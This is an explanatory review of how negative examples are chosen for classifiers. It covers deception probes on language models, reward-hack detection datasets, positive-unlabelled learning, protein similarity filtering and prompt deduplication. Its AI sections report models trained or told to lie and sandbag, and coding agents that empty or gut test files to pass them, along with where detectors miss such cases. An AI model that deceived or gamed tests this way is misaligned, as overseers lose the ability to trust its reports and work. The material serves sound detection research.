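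Probes trained on contrast prompts can sometimes detect more than which instruction the model received. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told models to give wrong answers to mathematics questions and found that probes could separate the answers where the models obeyed from those where they did not.

### Choosing directions in the activations

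A developer can also keep the training examples and restrict what the probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model then read the training examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the difference, and rated how well that difference was likely to carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that received the highest rating twice.

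A probe restricted to these directions scored 0.881 on reports in which a simulated trading bot could conceal its use of inside information, while a probe that used all the activations scored 0.706. On sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the restriction raised the score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

Using labelled examples from the test domain to choose directions gave scores of 0.929 and 0.832. These are upper limits, since a developer would not have such labels for a new kind of deception. But the probes learned their weights from the role-play scenarios alone, so those scenarios contained more useful information than an ordinary probe had extracted. Yoo and Skapars tested one language model and one source of training data.

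This experiment also excludes the hardest cases, because GPT-4o graded each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. The insider-trading test has the role-play problem too, because the model is playing a trading bot and may not treat its manager as a real person it could deceive.

### Lies learned in training

Developers worry most about lies that would come from a model's training rather than from a prompt. To study such lies, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something. One behaves as if the user is female, for example by using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

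The honest examples come from similar questions about things the model has no reason to hide. The model with a secret about gender, for example, also has to say whether it knows the user's age or hair colour. These answers are hard negatives, since a probe can't succeed on them by detecting that a question is about what the model knows.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The instruction probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When the researchers put the gender secrets in a system prompt instead of training the models to keep them, the follow-up probe still scored 0.85, so the training seems to have caused its decline. The instruction probe did poorly on these secrets whether they were prompted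 or trained.

The threshold accounts for part of the loss. Cooney and colleagues set it so that each probe would flag 1% of answers to Alpaca's general instructions, which are easy negatives and have little in common with questions about secrets. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so the instruction probe's scores contained information that its threshold left mostly unused.

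The threshold also affects published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. After Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues also had to show that their models believed what they were hiding. They kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They then checked whether the beliefs affected behaviour in unfamiliar tasks. The gender secrets affected behaviour in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female had assumed that the user was male 23% of the time, so its denials may not have been lies.

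Selecting answers by their written reasoning favours any detector that reads the reasoning. A language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the highest of the four detectors tested, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of its lead to this selection. The selection also excluded lies that don't show in the reasoning, which are the lies developers would most need a probe to detect.

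## Rare misbehaviour among thousands of ordinary records

Cooney and colleagues had to train models to keep secrets because models seldom lie unprompted. A company that monitors a deployed model also has few positive examples. It may have three confirmed cases of deception and thousands of ordinary records that nobody has read. It has to decide how many of those records to train on, and whether it can safely treat them as negatives.

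### A few positives against 1,750 negatives

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares two ways of training probes with between 1 and 150 positive examples. Balanced training uses as many negatives as positives, while imbalanced training uses all the negatives available. One task is to detect spam, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives. The other is to detect dishonest answers to MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, with 340 honest answers as negatives.

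The table shows how much better the probes did with imbalanced training, averaged over the five probe types with the highest AUC. The text messages come from a spam data set that the probes were not trained on.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
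| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

With ten or fewer positives, the extra negatives helped on both tasks. With 50 or more, the gain in AUC almost disappeared, probably because balanced training then also had 50 or more negatives. The results on text messages are mixed at best. A probe trained on 1,750 ordinary emails learns what ordinary email looks like, which may be little help with text messages.

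The tests were also fairly easy. Tyagi and Heimersheim removed emails that the underlying language model misclassified when asked directly whether they were spam, so the probes were never tested on them. They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for modern models, and that detecting it doesn't guarantee detecting a new kind of misalignment.

### Why the class ratio cannot explain the gain

When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko added normal comments to their training data, their classifier missed more abuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes avoid this effect by giving the two classes equal total weight. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, a study of cheating by coding agents, write out the quantity that such a probe minimises:

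$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i s_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)$$

Here *x*ᵢ holds the activations for example *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 for a positive and −1 for a negative, and the probe learns *w* and *b*. The first term penalises large weights in *w*, and *C* sets how much errors count relative to that penalty. Each example is weighted by *s*ᵢ, the total number of examples divided by twice the number in its class.

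With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has a weight of 175.5 and each negative about 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 877.5. With five of each, every example has a weight of 1 and each class has a total weight of 5. The classes count equally in both cases, so the change in class ratio can't explain the improvement.

Better coverage of ordinary cases can keep a probe from relying on accidental differences between the classes. Suppose the training data has five spam emails and five ordinary ones. If the ordinary emails all happen to be shorter than the spam, a probe can separate the classes by length. Among 1,750 ordinary emails, many will be as long as the spam, so the probe has to use a feature that distinguishes spam from nearly all of them.

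The weighting makes the total weight of the examples 175.5 times as large in the imbalanced case, while the penalty on large probe weights stays the same. The penalty therefore has much less effect on the probe, which could explain some of the gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim also plotted results with *C* tuned for each probe, but the average gains in the table come from a fixed *C*.

### Spam written by a language model

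A developer with too few positive examples can also generate more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and had it write new ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives worked best. It raised the AUC by 0.026 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best.

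Performance fell when generated emails expanded the set tenfold or twentyfold, particularly when there were very few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. If three real emails become 60, 57 of them are generated. Probes that compare each email with the average of each class did much worse, because the spam average then comes mostly from emails GPT-4o-mini wrote. Probes on sparse autoencoder features, however, kept improving even at twentyfold expansion.

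All the generated emails were positives, so GPT-4o-mini's style was a clue to the label, as the style of a single source can be in a pooled data set. Having the same model also write ordinary emails might allow a larger expansion, but the experiment did not test this.

People should also check generated positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of their generated emails were very similar to one another. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, a set of coding-agent records. Three software engineers reviewed the generated records and accepted about 81%. They rejected more of the records showing kinds of cheating that are harder to define. Reviewers would probably find it harder still to judge generated examples of a misbehaviour they had seen only three times.

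### Misbehaviour among the negatives

Using thousands of ordinary records is risky if nobody has checked them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a data set called MALT with 8,229 AI agent runs that it presumes are benign. Based on a human-reviewed sample, it expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. The data set has only 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored or ignores its constraints. The 490 mislabelled runs probably include other kinds of behaviour too, but a developer who used all the presumed-benign runs as negative examples could train a detector to ignore more reward hacks than it learns to catch.

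Learning from positive and unlabelled data is a field of statistics that deals with this problem. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that reviewers in this setting label only true positives. A labelled record is therefore both positive and labelled, and the probability of that is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = P(\text{positive} \mid x) \times P(\text{labelled} \mid x, \text{positive})$$

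They then assume that every positive has the same chance *c* of getting a label, whatever its features. The last factor becomes *c*:

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{positive} \mid x)$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain misbehaviour and reviewers have found a random 20 of them, so *c* is 0.2. The developer treats the remaining 9,980 records as negatives, including the other 80 that contain misbehaviour. A classifier trained on these labels learns the probability that a record is labelled. It gives a record that is 90% likely to contain misbehaviour a score of 0.18, and one that is 10% likely a score of 0.02.

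No record can score above 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. The records are still ranked correctly, because multiplying every probability by 0.2 doesn't change their order. The developer can divide the scores by 0.2 or lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. A probe that gives the classes equal weight doesn't output these probabilities directly, so the developer would have to undo the weighting first.

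Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging the classifier's scores on known positives that it did not train on. If those records are unmistakably positive, each should score *c*. In an artificial example with 20% of the positives labelled, 20 such records gave an estimate of 0.193.

Hidden positives distort test scores too. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct the scores if the share of positives among the unlabelled examples is known. Suppose a detector has a true AUC of 0.95, but 6% of the examples treated as negatives in the test set are hidden positives that score like the labelled ones. The detector ranks a labelled positive above a hidden one only half the time, so its measured AUC is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5, or 0.923.

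### When reviewers find only the obvious cases

The assumption of a constant *c* fails if some misbehaviour is easier to find. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled positives may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The chance of a label then depends on the record, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) replaces *c* with a function *e*(*x*):

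$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = e(x) \times P(\text{positive} \mid x)$$

This can put records in the wrong order. Suppose reviewers find half the cases in which an agent deletes a test, but only 2% of those in which it cheats inside a long calculation. A record that certainly contains a cheated calculation gets a score of 0.02, while an honest-looking record with a 10% chance of containing a deleted test gets 0.05 and ranks higher. No single threshold can correct this error because it varies with *x*, as in the selection formula.

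*PUe* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each labelled positive by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. In the example, a subtle case would have a weight of 50 and an obvious one a weight of 2. The developer has to estimate those chances, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of misbehaviour that reviewers never find.

Jiang and colleagues ran into that problem with 173,561 runs of a small coding agent. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge read only runs that passed or changed the visible tests, skipping those with very short solutions. Runs it did not read counted as honest. Further judging found another 8,413 shortcuts, so the original screen had found about 75% of the 34,273 now known.

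In many of the missed cases, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a solution, and the length rule had excluded the run. Two detectors trained on the original labels ranked these runs above honest failures only 16% and 20% of the time. Both had AUCs of at least 0.98 on the original test labels, which missed the same kind of case as the training labels. A detector that averages its eight highest token scores ranked the missed cases above honest failures 80% of the time.

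In a random sample of 1,000 unjudged runs in which the agent could edit the tests, 104 contained shortcuts, and 99 of those involved an emptied or gutted test file. Random sampling works well when a tenth of the unread records are positive, but if only one in 10,000 were positive, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

### What counts as one example

The table compares the definitions in Jiang and colleagues' data set and in MALT.

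| | Jiang and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| One example | Up to three turns of work on one programming problem | A complete run on a software or research task |
| Positive | The final code or tests show an attempt to cheat | A reviewer confirmed an attempt at a listed behaviour |
| Ordinary behaviour | Any other run, including an honest but wrong solution | A run that reviewers judged benign, or an unreviewed run with no detected behaviour |

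Both count a failed attempt as a positive. Jiang and colleagues also tested labelling a run positive only if the cheating fooled the visible tests. On problems with editable tests, their own detectors detected attempts with AUCs of 0.962 to 0.998 when trained on attempts, but 0.133 to 0.650 when trained on successes. With 294 positives under either definition, two detectors still scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on attempts and 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on successes, so the difference isn't explained by successes being much rarer.

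Failed attempts counted as negatives under the success definition, so the detectors learned to treat them as ordinary. Removing them from the negatives raised the two low scores only to 0.51 and 0.65, so mislabelling was only part of the cause. The definition mattered much less when the agent could not edit the tests, and some detectors then reached 0.99 with either definition.

The agent's instructions also affect how realistic the positives are. Jiang and colleagues told their agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and in the version with read-only tests they also said that recognising the example inputs was acceptable. Removing this permission cut the shortcut rate in that version from 22% to 0.9%. The detectors still caught 70% to 87% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of honest runs, which is encouraging, though 37 is a small sample.

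The models that reward hacked in METR's MALT dataset were not told to do so. METR found these cases by searching existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and by using automated classification. It warns that the share of positives in MALT is therefore not a base rate. For the sandbagging examples, the models were told to sandbag, and they often mentioned the instructions in their reasoning. METR had another model edit out those mentions, and ran the reasoning from ordinary runs through the same editor so that the editing would not reveal the label.

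A single label for a whole run can be very coarse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes 169 records of AI agents doing research. All of them contain reward hacking, and 128 contain hacks that the researchers inserted. The median record has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. A probe that averages activations over such a record mixes those from the hack with those from hundreds of ordinary commands. Labelling each command avoids this, but then most of the labels are negative, even in a record that contains cheating.

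Long records are hard for prompted language models as well. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public data sets on reward hacking. Where a hack had no clean counterpart, they added one from the same task or source if they could. The four strongest models with results on all six sources tested were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain multi-turn tool use, than on the rest. Quan and colleagues caution that length, task, format and labelling method all differ between these sources, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences makes detection harder.

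## Protein classifiers and the removal of similar sequences

Biologists who train protein classifiers have much the same problem as developers who monitor AI agents. The biologists may know a few hundred proteins that do a certain job, but they seldom know which proteins don't. Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues (2014) note in *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* that databases rarely record such negatives, so researchers choose them by rules of thumb. Many of these rules depend on similarity. Biologists delete near-copies from their data, and some also reject any negative that is too similar to a positive.

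### Proteins with common ancestors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. The sequence identity of two proteins is the percentage of positions at which their letters match after a program has aligned them. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor often have similar sequences and functions, so a database may hold many slightly different versions of one protein from different species.

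Splitting such data at random therefore causes leakage between the training and test sets. *Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction and Its Applications in Drug Discovery* (Charih, Green and Biggar, 2025) describes how this affects classifiers that predict whether two proteins bind. A test pair is easiest to classify if both of its proteins also occur in the training data and hardest if neither does. A classifier that does well on the easy pairs is unlikely to do as well across all the proteins of an organism.

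Near-copies also give well-studied families too much weight. BioGRID, a database of protein interactions, lists over a million physical interactions for humans and 180,511 for baker's yeast, the next best-covered organism. For some organisms, it lists fewer than a hundred. Medically important proteins, such as the tumour suppressor p53, have more known partners than obscure ones, partly because researchers have studied them more.

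### How CD-HIT decides what to keep

CD-HIT is a widely used program for removing similar sequences. *Probing Metagenomics by Rapid Cluster Analysis of Very Large Datasets* (2008) describes its method. The program sorts the sequences by length and makes the longest one the representative of the first cluster. It then compares each remaining sequence with the existing representatives. If the sequence meets the chosen similarity threshold with one of them, it joins that representative's cluster. Otherwise, it becomes the representative of a new cluster. The developer keeps only the representatives.

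Aligning every sequence with every representative would be slow, so CD-HIT first counts the short "words" that two sequences share. *DNACLUST* (2011), which presents a competing program, explains that very different counts make a close match unlikely. For example, if two 100-letter sequences differ at ten positions, without gaps, they must share at least 79 of their 99 two-letter words, because each difference changes at most two words. If two sequences share fewer, they cannot be 90% identical without gaps, and the program can skip the alignment.

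The method is called greedy because the program never revisits a decision. Suppose the threshold is 40% and protein A is the longest of three. A is 45% identical to B and 25% identical to C, while B and C are 50% identical. CD-HIT keeps A, deletes B because it is too similar to A, and keeps C because only A is left to compare it with. If B were the longest, CD-HIT would delete both A and C. The selection therefore depends on the proteins' lengths, whether or not the longest are the most informative.

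CD-HIT also ignores labels. If a developer runs it on positives and negatives together, it can delete a negative for resembling a longer positive.

### Three comparisons of thresholds

Charih and colleagues report that 40% sequence identity is a common threshold, but they know of no rigorous study of how the threshold affects performance on new proteins. Some developers have compared thresholds for their own classifiers, but the results are hard to interpret because changing the threshold usually changed the test set as well as the training set.

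Orfanoudaki, Markaki and colleagues (2017), in *MatureP*, trained classifiers to distinguish proteins that the bacterium *E. coli* exports from those that stay in its cytoplasm, the interior of the cell. They then repeated the training after removing similar sequences at a 40% threshold, using an algorithm other than CD-HIT. This cut the cytoplasmic proteins from 2,365 to 1,070 and the exported ones from 505 to at most 247. They report two AUCs for each of two classifiers, 0.896 and 0.848 for the main one and 0.955 and 0.928 for the other. The lower figure in each pair appears to be for the reduced data.

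Orfanoudaki and colleagues report no significant change in performance but describe no statistical test. If the lower figures belong to the reduced data, the main classifier ranked 15.2% of pairs wrongly instead of 10.4%, an increase of nearly half. The reduction also applied to the test proteins, so the loss could come from less training data or from fewer near-copies of training proteins in the test set. The researchers reduced the two classes separately, so an exported protein could stay in the data even if it resembled a cytoplasmic one.

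In *Application of a hierarchical enzyme classification method*, Mohammed and Guda (2015) compared thresholds of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% for a classifier that decides whether a protein is an enzyme and, if so, which of 1,921 kinds of reaction it speeds up. The classifier was most accurate at 70%. However, they built and tested a separate version on each reduced data set, so lowering the threshold left fewer examples per class and made the test harder.

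A comparison with BLAST suggests that the harder test accounts for part of the decline. Mohammed and Guda used BLAST to give each test protein the label of its closest match in the training data. BLAST's accuracy fell more than their classifier's as the threshold dropped, as one would expect if the test proteins had fewer close relatives in the training data.

Bull and Doig (2015), in *Properties of Protein Drug Target Classes*, also tested their classifiers on fixed data. They wanted to identify proteins that could be drug targets, and used the targets of approved drugs as positives. For five groups of proteins, they trained classifiers on the full data and on data reduced at thresholds from 20% to 90%, then tested each classifier on its own reduced set and on the whole group. The scores below are the geometric mean of the shares of targets and of non-targets that the classifier labelled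 correctly.

| Group | Proteins left at 20% | Trained and tested on the reduced set | Trained on the reduced set, tested on the whole group | Trained and tested on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer proteins | 403 of 831 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPCRs | 57 of 827 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Ion channels | 68 of 320 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Kinases | 102 of 661 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Proteases | 117 of 531 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

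For GPCRs, a large family of receptors, the classifier scored 0.87 on the reduced set but 0.70 on the whole family. A developer who saw only the first score would have thought that the 20% threshold did no harm. The cancer proteins lost little, probably because they come from many families and have fewer close relatives in the group.

According to Bull and Doig, the losses occur because the program that removes near-copies compares proteins by sequence, while their classifier compares them by up to 105 features, including how strongly a protein repels water and how many parts of the body produce it. When two proteins have similar sequences but very different features, deleting one removes information that the classifier could have used.

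But the test on the whole group favours high similarity thresholds. The full training set of 827 GPCRs contains close relatives of most of the test proteins, while the set of 57 does not. A fairer comparison would hold out entire families for testing and vary the threshold only in the training data. None of the three studies reports such a test.

### CASPredict and the missing relatives

*CASPredict* (Yang, Huang and He, 2021) combines the two uses of similarity in a classifier for Cas proteins, which help bacteria destroy the genetic material of invading viruses and which researchers use to edit genes. Yang, Huang and He started with the 293 Cas proteins that curators of the UniProt database had reviewed by hand. They excluded sequences with ambiguous letters and used CD-HIT with a threshold of 30% identity, which left 155 positives.

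They drew the negatives at random from reviewed proteins not labelled as Cas, kept only those less than 40% similar to every positive, and then matched the two classes in number and length. Matching the lengths removed length as a possible shortcut. However, the similarity rule removed the hard negatives, such as a protein that shares an ancestor with a Cas protein but does another job. In the selection formula, P(selected | *x*, negative) is zero for any protein at least 40% similar to a positive, so that degree of similarity looks like conclusive evidence that a protein is Cas.

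A randomly chosen protein seldom resembles a Cas protein, so a random sample of 155 would have contained few hard negatives, and the rule may have removed few proteins. Yang and colleagues do not say how many it removed, but it ensured that no hard negatives remained.

The classifier classifies a protein by how often each pair of adjacent amino acids occurs in it. Its accuracy in cross-validation was 84.84%. The 30% threshold makes this result more credible for the positives, since recognising near-copies of training examples could not have helped. For the negatives, the figure may be too high, because the similarity rule also applied to the test proteins.

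Yang and colleagues also retrained their classifier without seven Cas proteins from families missing from the training data of an older tool, HMMCAS, then tested both tools on those proteins and seven negatives. The retrained classifier recognised all seven Cas proteins and wrongly flagged one negative, while HMMCAS recognised one Cas protein and flagged no negatives. This is encouraging evidence that the classifier can recognise unfamiliar families, but the sample is tiny and the negatives had passed the similarity rule.

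On a further test set, the classifier caught 46 of 64 proteins listed as Cas and flagged 6 of 64 others. Yang and colleagues call this test set flawed because curators had not reviewed the 64 positives. The negatives were another random sample, so this test also provides little evidence of how the classifier handles relatives of Cas proteins.

Even the false-positive rate on random proteins is high for a search of a whole organism. In a bacterium with 4,000 proteins, eight of them Cas proteins, fewer than 2% of the proteins the classifier flagged would be Cas proteins at these rates. The web service therefore also compares each flagged protein with profiles of 157 known Cas families. A match makes the prediction more reliable, but a Cas protein from an unknown family may not match any profile.

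### Protein pairs that do not bind

Researchers who predict whether two proteins bind face a similar choice of negative examples. Experiments can show that a pair binds, but it is difficult to prove that a pair never does. According to *Novel semantic similarity measure improves an integrative approach* (2013), the most common method was to pair proteins from different parts of the cell or from different biological processes. Proteins that never meet are unlikely to bind, so the negative labels are usually right.

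Ben-Hur and Noble warned in 2006 that choosing negative examples by cell location makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Ben-Hur repeated the warning in a 2022 paper with Neumann, Roy and colleagues, *On the choice of negative examples for prediction of host-pathogen protein interactions*, which explains that the choice makes the problem easier. A classifier can recognise that two proteins belong in different places without learning whether they would bind. Orfanoudaki and colleagues' results suggest that recognising location could be easy, since one of their classifiers separated exported from cytoplasmic proteins with an AUC of 0.90 using only the proportions of amino acids.

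Neumann and colleagues then measured the effect of choosing negatives that are unlike the known binding partners. They used a method that other researchers had published in 2016 for predicting which human proteins a virus or other pathogen binds to. If a pathogen protein binds to a certain human protein, the method does not use similar human proteins as negatives for that pathogen protein. Neumann and colleagues varied the permitted similarity from 10% to 100%, where 100% means choosing pairs at random from those not known to bind. They tested four classifiers on two sets of positives, of 5,445 and 50,681 interactions.

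With the strictest limit, all four classifiers were almost perfect, including a simple one that counts three-letter words in each protein. As the limit loosened, their scores fell, and the simple classifier ended up little better than chance. Only the most complex classifier remained reasonably accurate on random pairs. The positives were the same throughout, so a developer could make nearly any of these classifiers look excellent by changing the negatives.

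The argument for the rule is that some pairs not known to bind actually do, just as other unlabelled examples used as negatives can be positives. Random pairing seldom produces such pairs if binding is rare. Humans have about 20,000 proteins, which gives about 200 million possible pairs, and over a million of these are known to interact. Even if another four million interactions were undiscovered, only about 2% of random pairs would be mislabelled. The 2016 method's designers argued that interactions between hosts and pathogens are more common, which would strengthen the case for the rule.

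Neumann and colleagues accept that a developer may apply the rule to the training data alone, since the test then stays realistic. They doubt that this would help, because the training negatives would differ from the test negatives. Some of them had earlier studied proteins and chemical compounds and found that classifiers trained on dissimilar negatives did worse than those trained on random pairs. The test negatives in that study were pairs with low measured binding strength, so its result is better evidence than one from a test on presumed negatives.

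Choosing negative pairs at random also introduces bias. Well-studied proteins with many known partners appear often in the positive pairs, but no more often than other proteins in negative pairs drawn evenly from all proteins. A classifier can then score well by recognising one of these proteins, such as p53, regardless of the other protein in the pair.

### Decoys that reveal themselves

Drug developers use classifiers to predict which small molecules will bind to a target protein. DUD-E, a data set for developing and testing such methods, contains 22,886 molecules known to bind to one of 102 targets, and over a million decoys that presumably don't. The decoys have similar physical properties to the binders, which makes them hard negatives in one respect. But the candidate decoys for each binder were also ranked by their structural similarity to it, and the most similar 75% were discarded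 to avoid including real binders by accident.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained a neural network for each target on the three-dimensional structures of the molecule and the protein, with an average AUC of 0.98. When they trained networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein, the average was still 0.98. Removing the protein only at test time changed the AUC of the original networks by an average of 0.0006, so those networks had hardly used the protein.

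A much simpler method, which labels each molecule by the most similar ones in the training data, had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 targets. Molecules that bind to the same target often resemble one another, which could explain these scores even if the decoys had no flaws. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues retested their molecule-only networks with new decoys, taken from the molecules that bind to other targets. The table gives the average AUCs.

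| Target used for testing | DUD-E decoys | Binders of other targets as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

A network that has no information about the protein and was trained on an unrelated target should do no better than chance. It did better than chance with the original decoys, because decoys for different targets share recognisable features. The advantage disappeared with the new decoys. The score of 0.927 on the same target comes from the resemblance among its binders, which helps in finding more molecules like the known ones but not in finding a drug for a new target.

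*Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* (2021) tried to improve DUD-E by generating decoys whose physical properties match the binders' more closely. On a measure of structural similarity to the binders, the new decoys averaged 0.26 and the old ones 0.25. The paper presents this as reassurance that the new decoys are no more likely to be real binders. But the similar scores also mean that a network could probably still use structure to tell decoys from binders, since the new decoys differ from the binders about as much as the old ones did.

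Repeating Chen and colleagues' check would show whether it does. The 2022 review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* repeats a recommendation to test models that receive only the molecule or only the protein. If the molecule-only model does as well as the full model, the full model's score is not evidence that it has learned how molecules and proteins fit together.

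### When similar proteins have different labels

Both uses of similarity assume that proteins with similar sequences tend to share a function. If they do, a near-copy adds little to the training data, and a supposed negative that closely resembles a positive may well be an undiscovered positive.

How far this holds depends on the label. Mohammed and Guda defend their threshold of 70% sequence identity by noting that enzyme functions diverge quickly below it. Clustering at 40% can therefore group enzymes with different functions and remove all but one of them. In Bull and Doig's data, only 115 of the 827 GPCRs are targets of approved drugs. Some of the others may become targets later, but belonging to the family does not determine a protein's label.

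The value of rejecting similar negatives depends on how many of them are mislabelled. Suppose 100 candidate negatives resemble known positives. If 90 of them are undiscovered positives, rejecting all 100 removes 90 wrong labels but also removes ten hard negatives. If only five are undiscovered positives, rejecting all 100 removes five wrong labels and 95 hard negatives.

Before using either rule on other data, such as prompts, a developer can check the assumption by having people label both members of each pair in a sample above the proposed threshold. If the labels often differ, the threshold is too low for removing near-copies, and the developer needs to check the negatives that resemble positives instead of deleting them.

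## Near-duplicate prompts and transcripts

Many similar prompts would fail that check, because a single word can decide whether a request is harmful. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites closely resembled the originals, and one turned a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread. A program that treats such pairs as duplicates may delete the harmless examples that a classifier most needs. But collections of harmful prompts contain a lot of real repetition, so developers need some rule for handling it.

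### Three ways to find duplicates

The simplest method removes exact copies. A program computes a hash of each text, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and deletes any text whose hash it has already recorded. The developer has to choose which parts of each example to hash. The data-preparation software described in *CuratorKIT* (2026) hashes the instruction and the response together for ordinary chat examples. Under that rule, one prompt with two different responses counts as two examples, so a classifier that reads only prompts would train on the same text twice.

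Near-copies need a measure of overlap. The usual one is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67. "Explain bomb construction" shares one of seven with the first prompt, so their similarity is 0.14. Programs often compare short sequences of words or characters instead, which takes word order into account. The table compares the first prompt with the other two.

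| Items compared | "How to make a bread" (opposite label) | "Explain bomb construction" (same label) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Three-word sequences | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Three-character sequences | 13/20 = 0.65 | 3/36 = 0.08 |

On all three measures, any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase also catches the bread prompt.

A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, so programs estimate similarity with a method called MinHash. It assigns every word a pseudo-random number and records the smallest number in each text. The bomb and bread prompts contain six different words in total, four of which appear in both. Each of the six is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the prompts have the same minimum only if that word is one of the four, so the chance of a match is 4/6, the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 different numberings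 gives 100 minimums for each text, and the fraction that match is usually within 0.1 of the true similarity.

The program can also avoid comparing most pairs by dividing the 100 minima into 20 bands of five and comparing two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance that two texts with similarity *s* are compared is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰, which is 94% for the bomb and bread prompts and 0.1% for the bomb prompt and its paraphrase.

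Developers find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a method for checking factual claims, adds a pass with embeddings because MinHash does not identify paraphrased claims.

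Embeddings also make mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compared them with SimHash, which gives similar texts similar codes, on one set of prompts. Embeddings discarded 14.7% of the prompts, with an over-pruning rate of 14.8%, while SimHash discarded 6.8%, with an over-pruning rate of 5.6%. Embeddings also left more near-duplicates behind (4.6% against 2.1%). A looser threshold would have discarded more prompts but left fewer duplicates, so the threshold alone can't explain both results.

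### Similar prompts with different labels

The bomb and bread prompts differ in a fifth of their words. In a longer prompt, one word makes less difference to the similarity score. If two prompts each have 30 distinct words and differ in one, they share 29 of the 31 distinct words they contain between them, a similarity of 0.94. They would count as duplicates under most thresholds in use, even if the differing word makes one of them harmful.

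Researchers create near-duplicate prompts on purpose. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) used GPT-4o to generate 30 pairs with the same verb and sentence structure, such as a question about how to kill a process and one about how to kill someone. Because only the noun differs, the pairs are useful for studying how a model responds to it.

If a program compares prompts across classes and keeps one from each near-duplicate pair, some of the prompts it deletes will be harmless ones that resemble attacks. This lowers P(selected | *x*, harmless) in the selection formula for prompts that use attackers' wording. CD-HIT also ignores labels when it removes similar proteins, so it has the same fault, but similar proteins share a label more often than prompts like these do.

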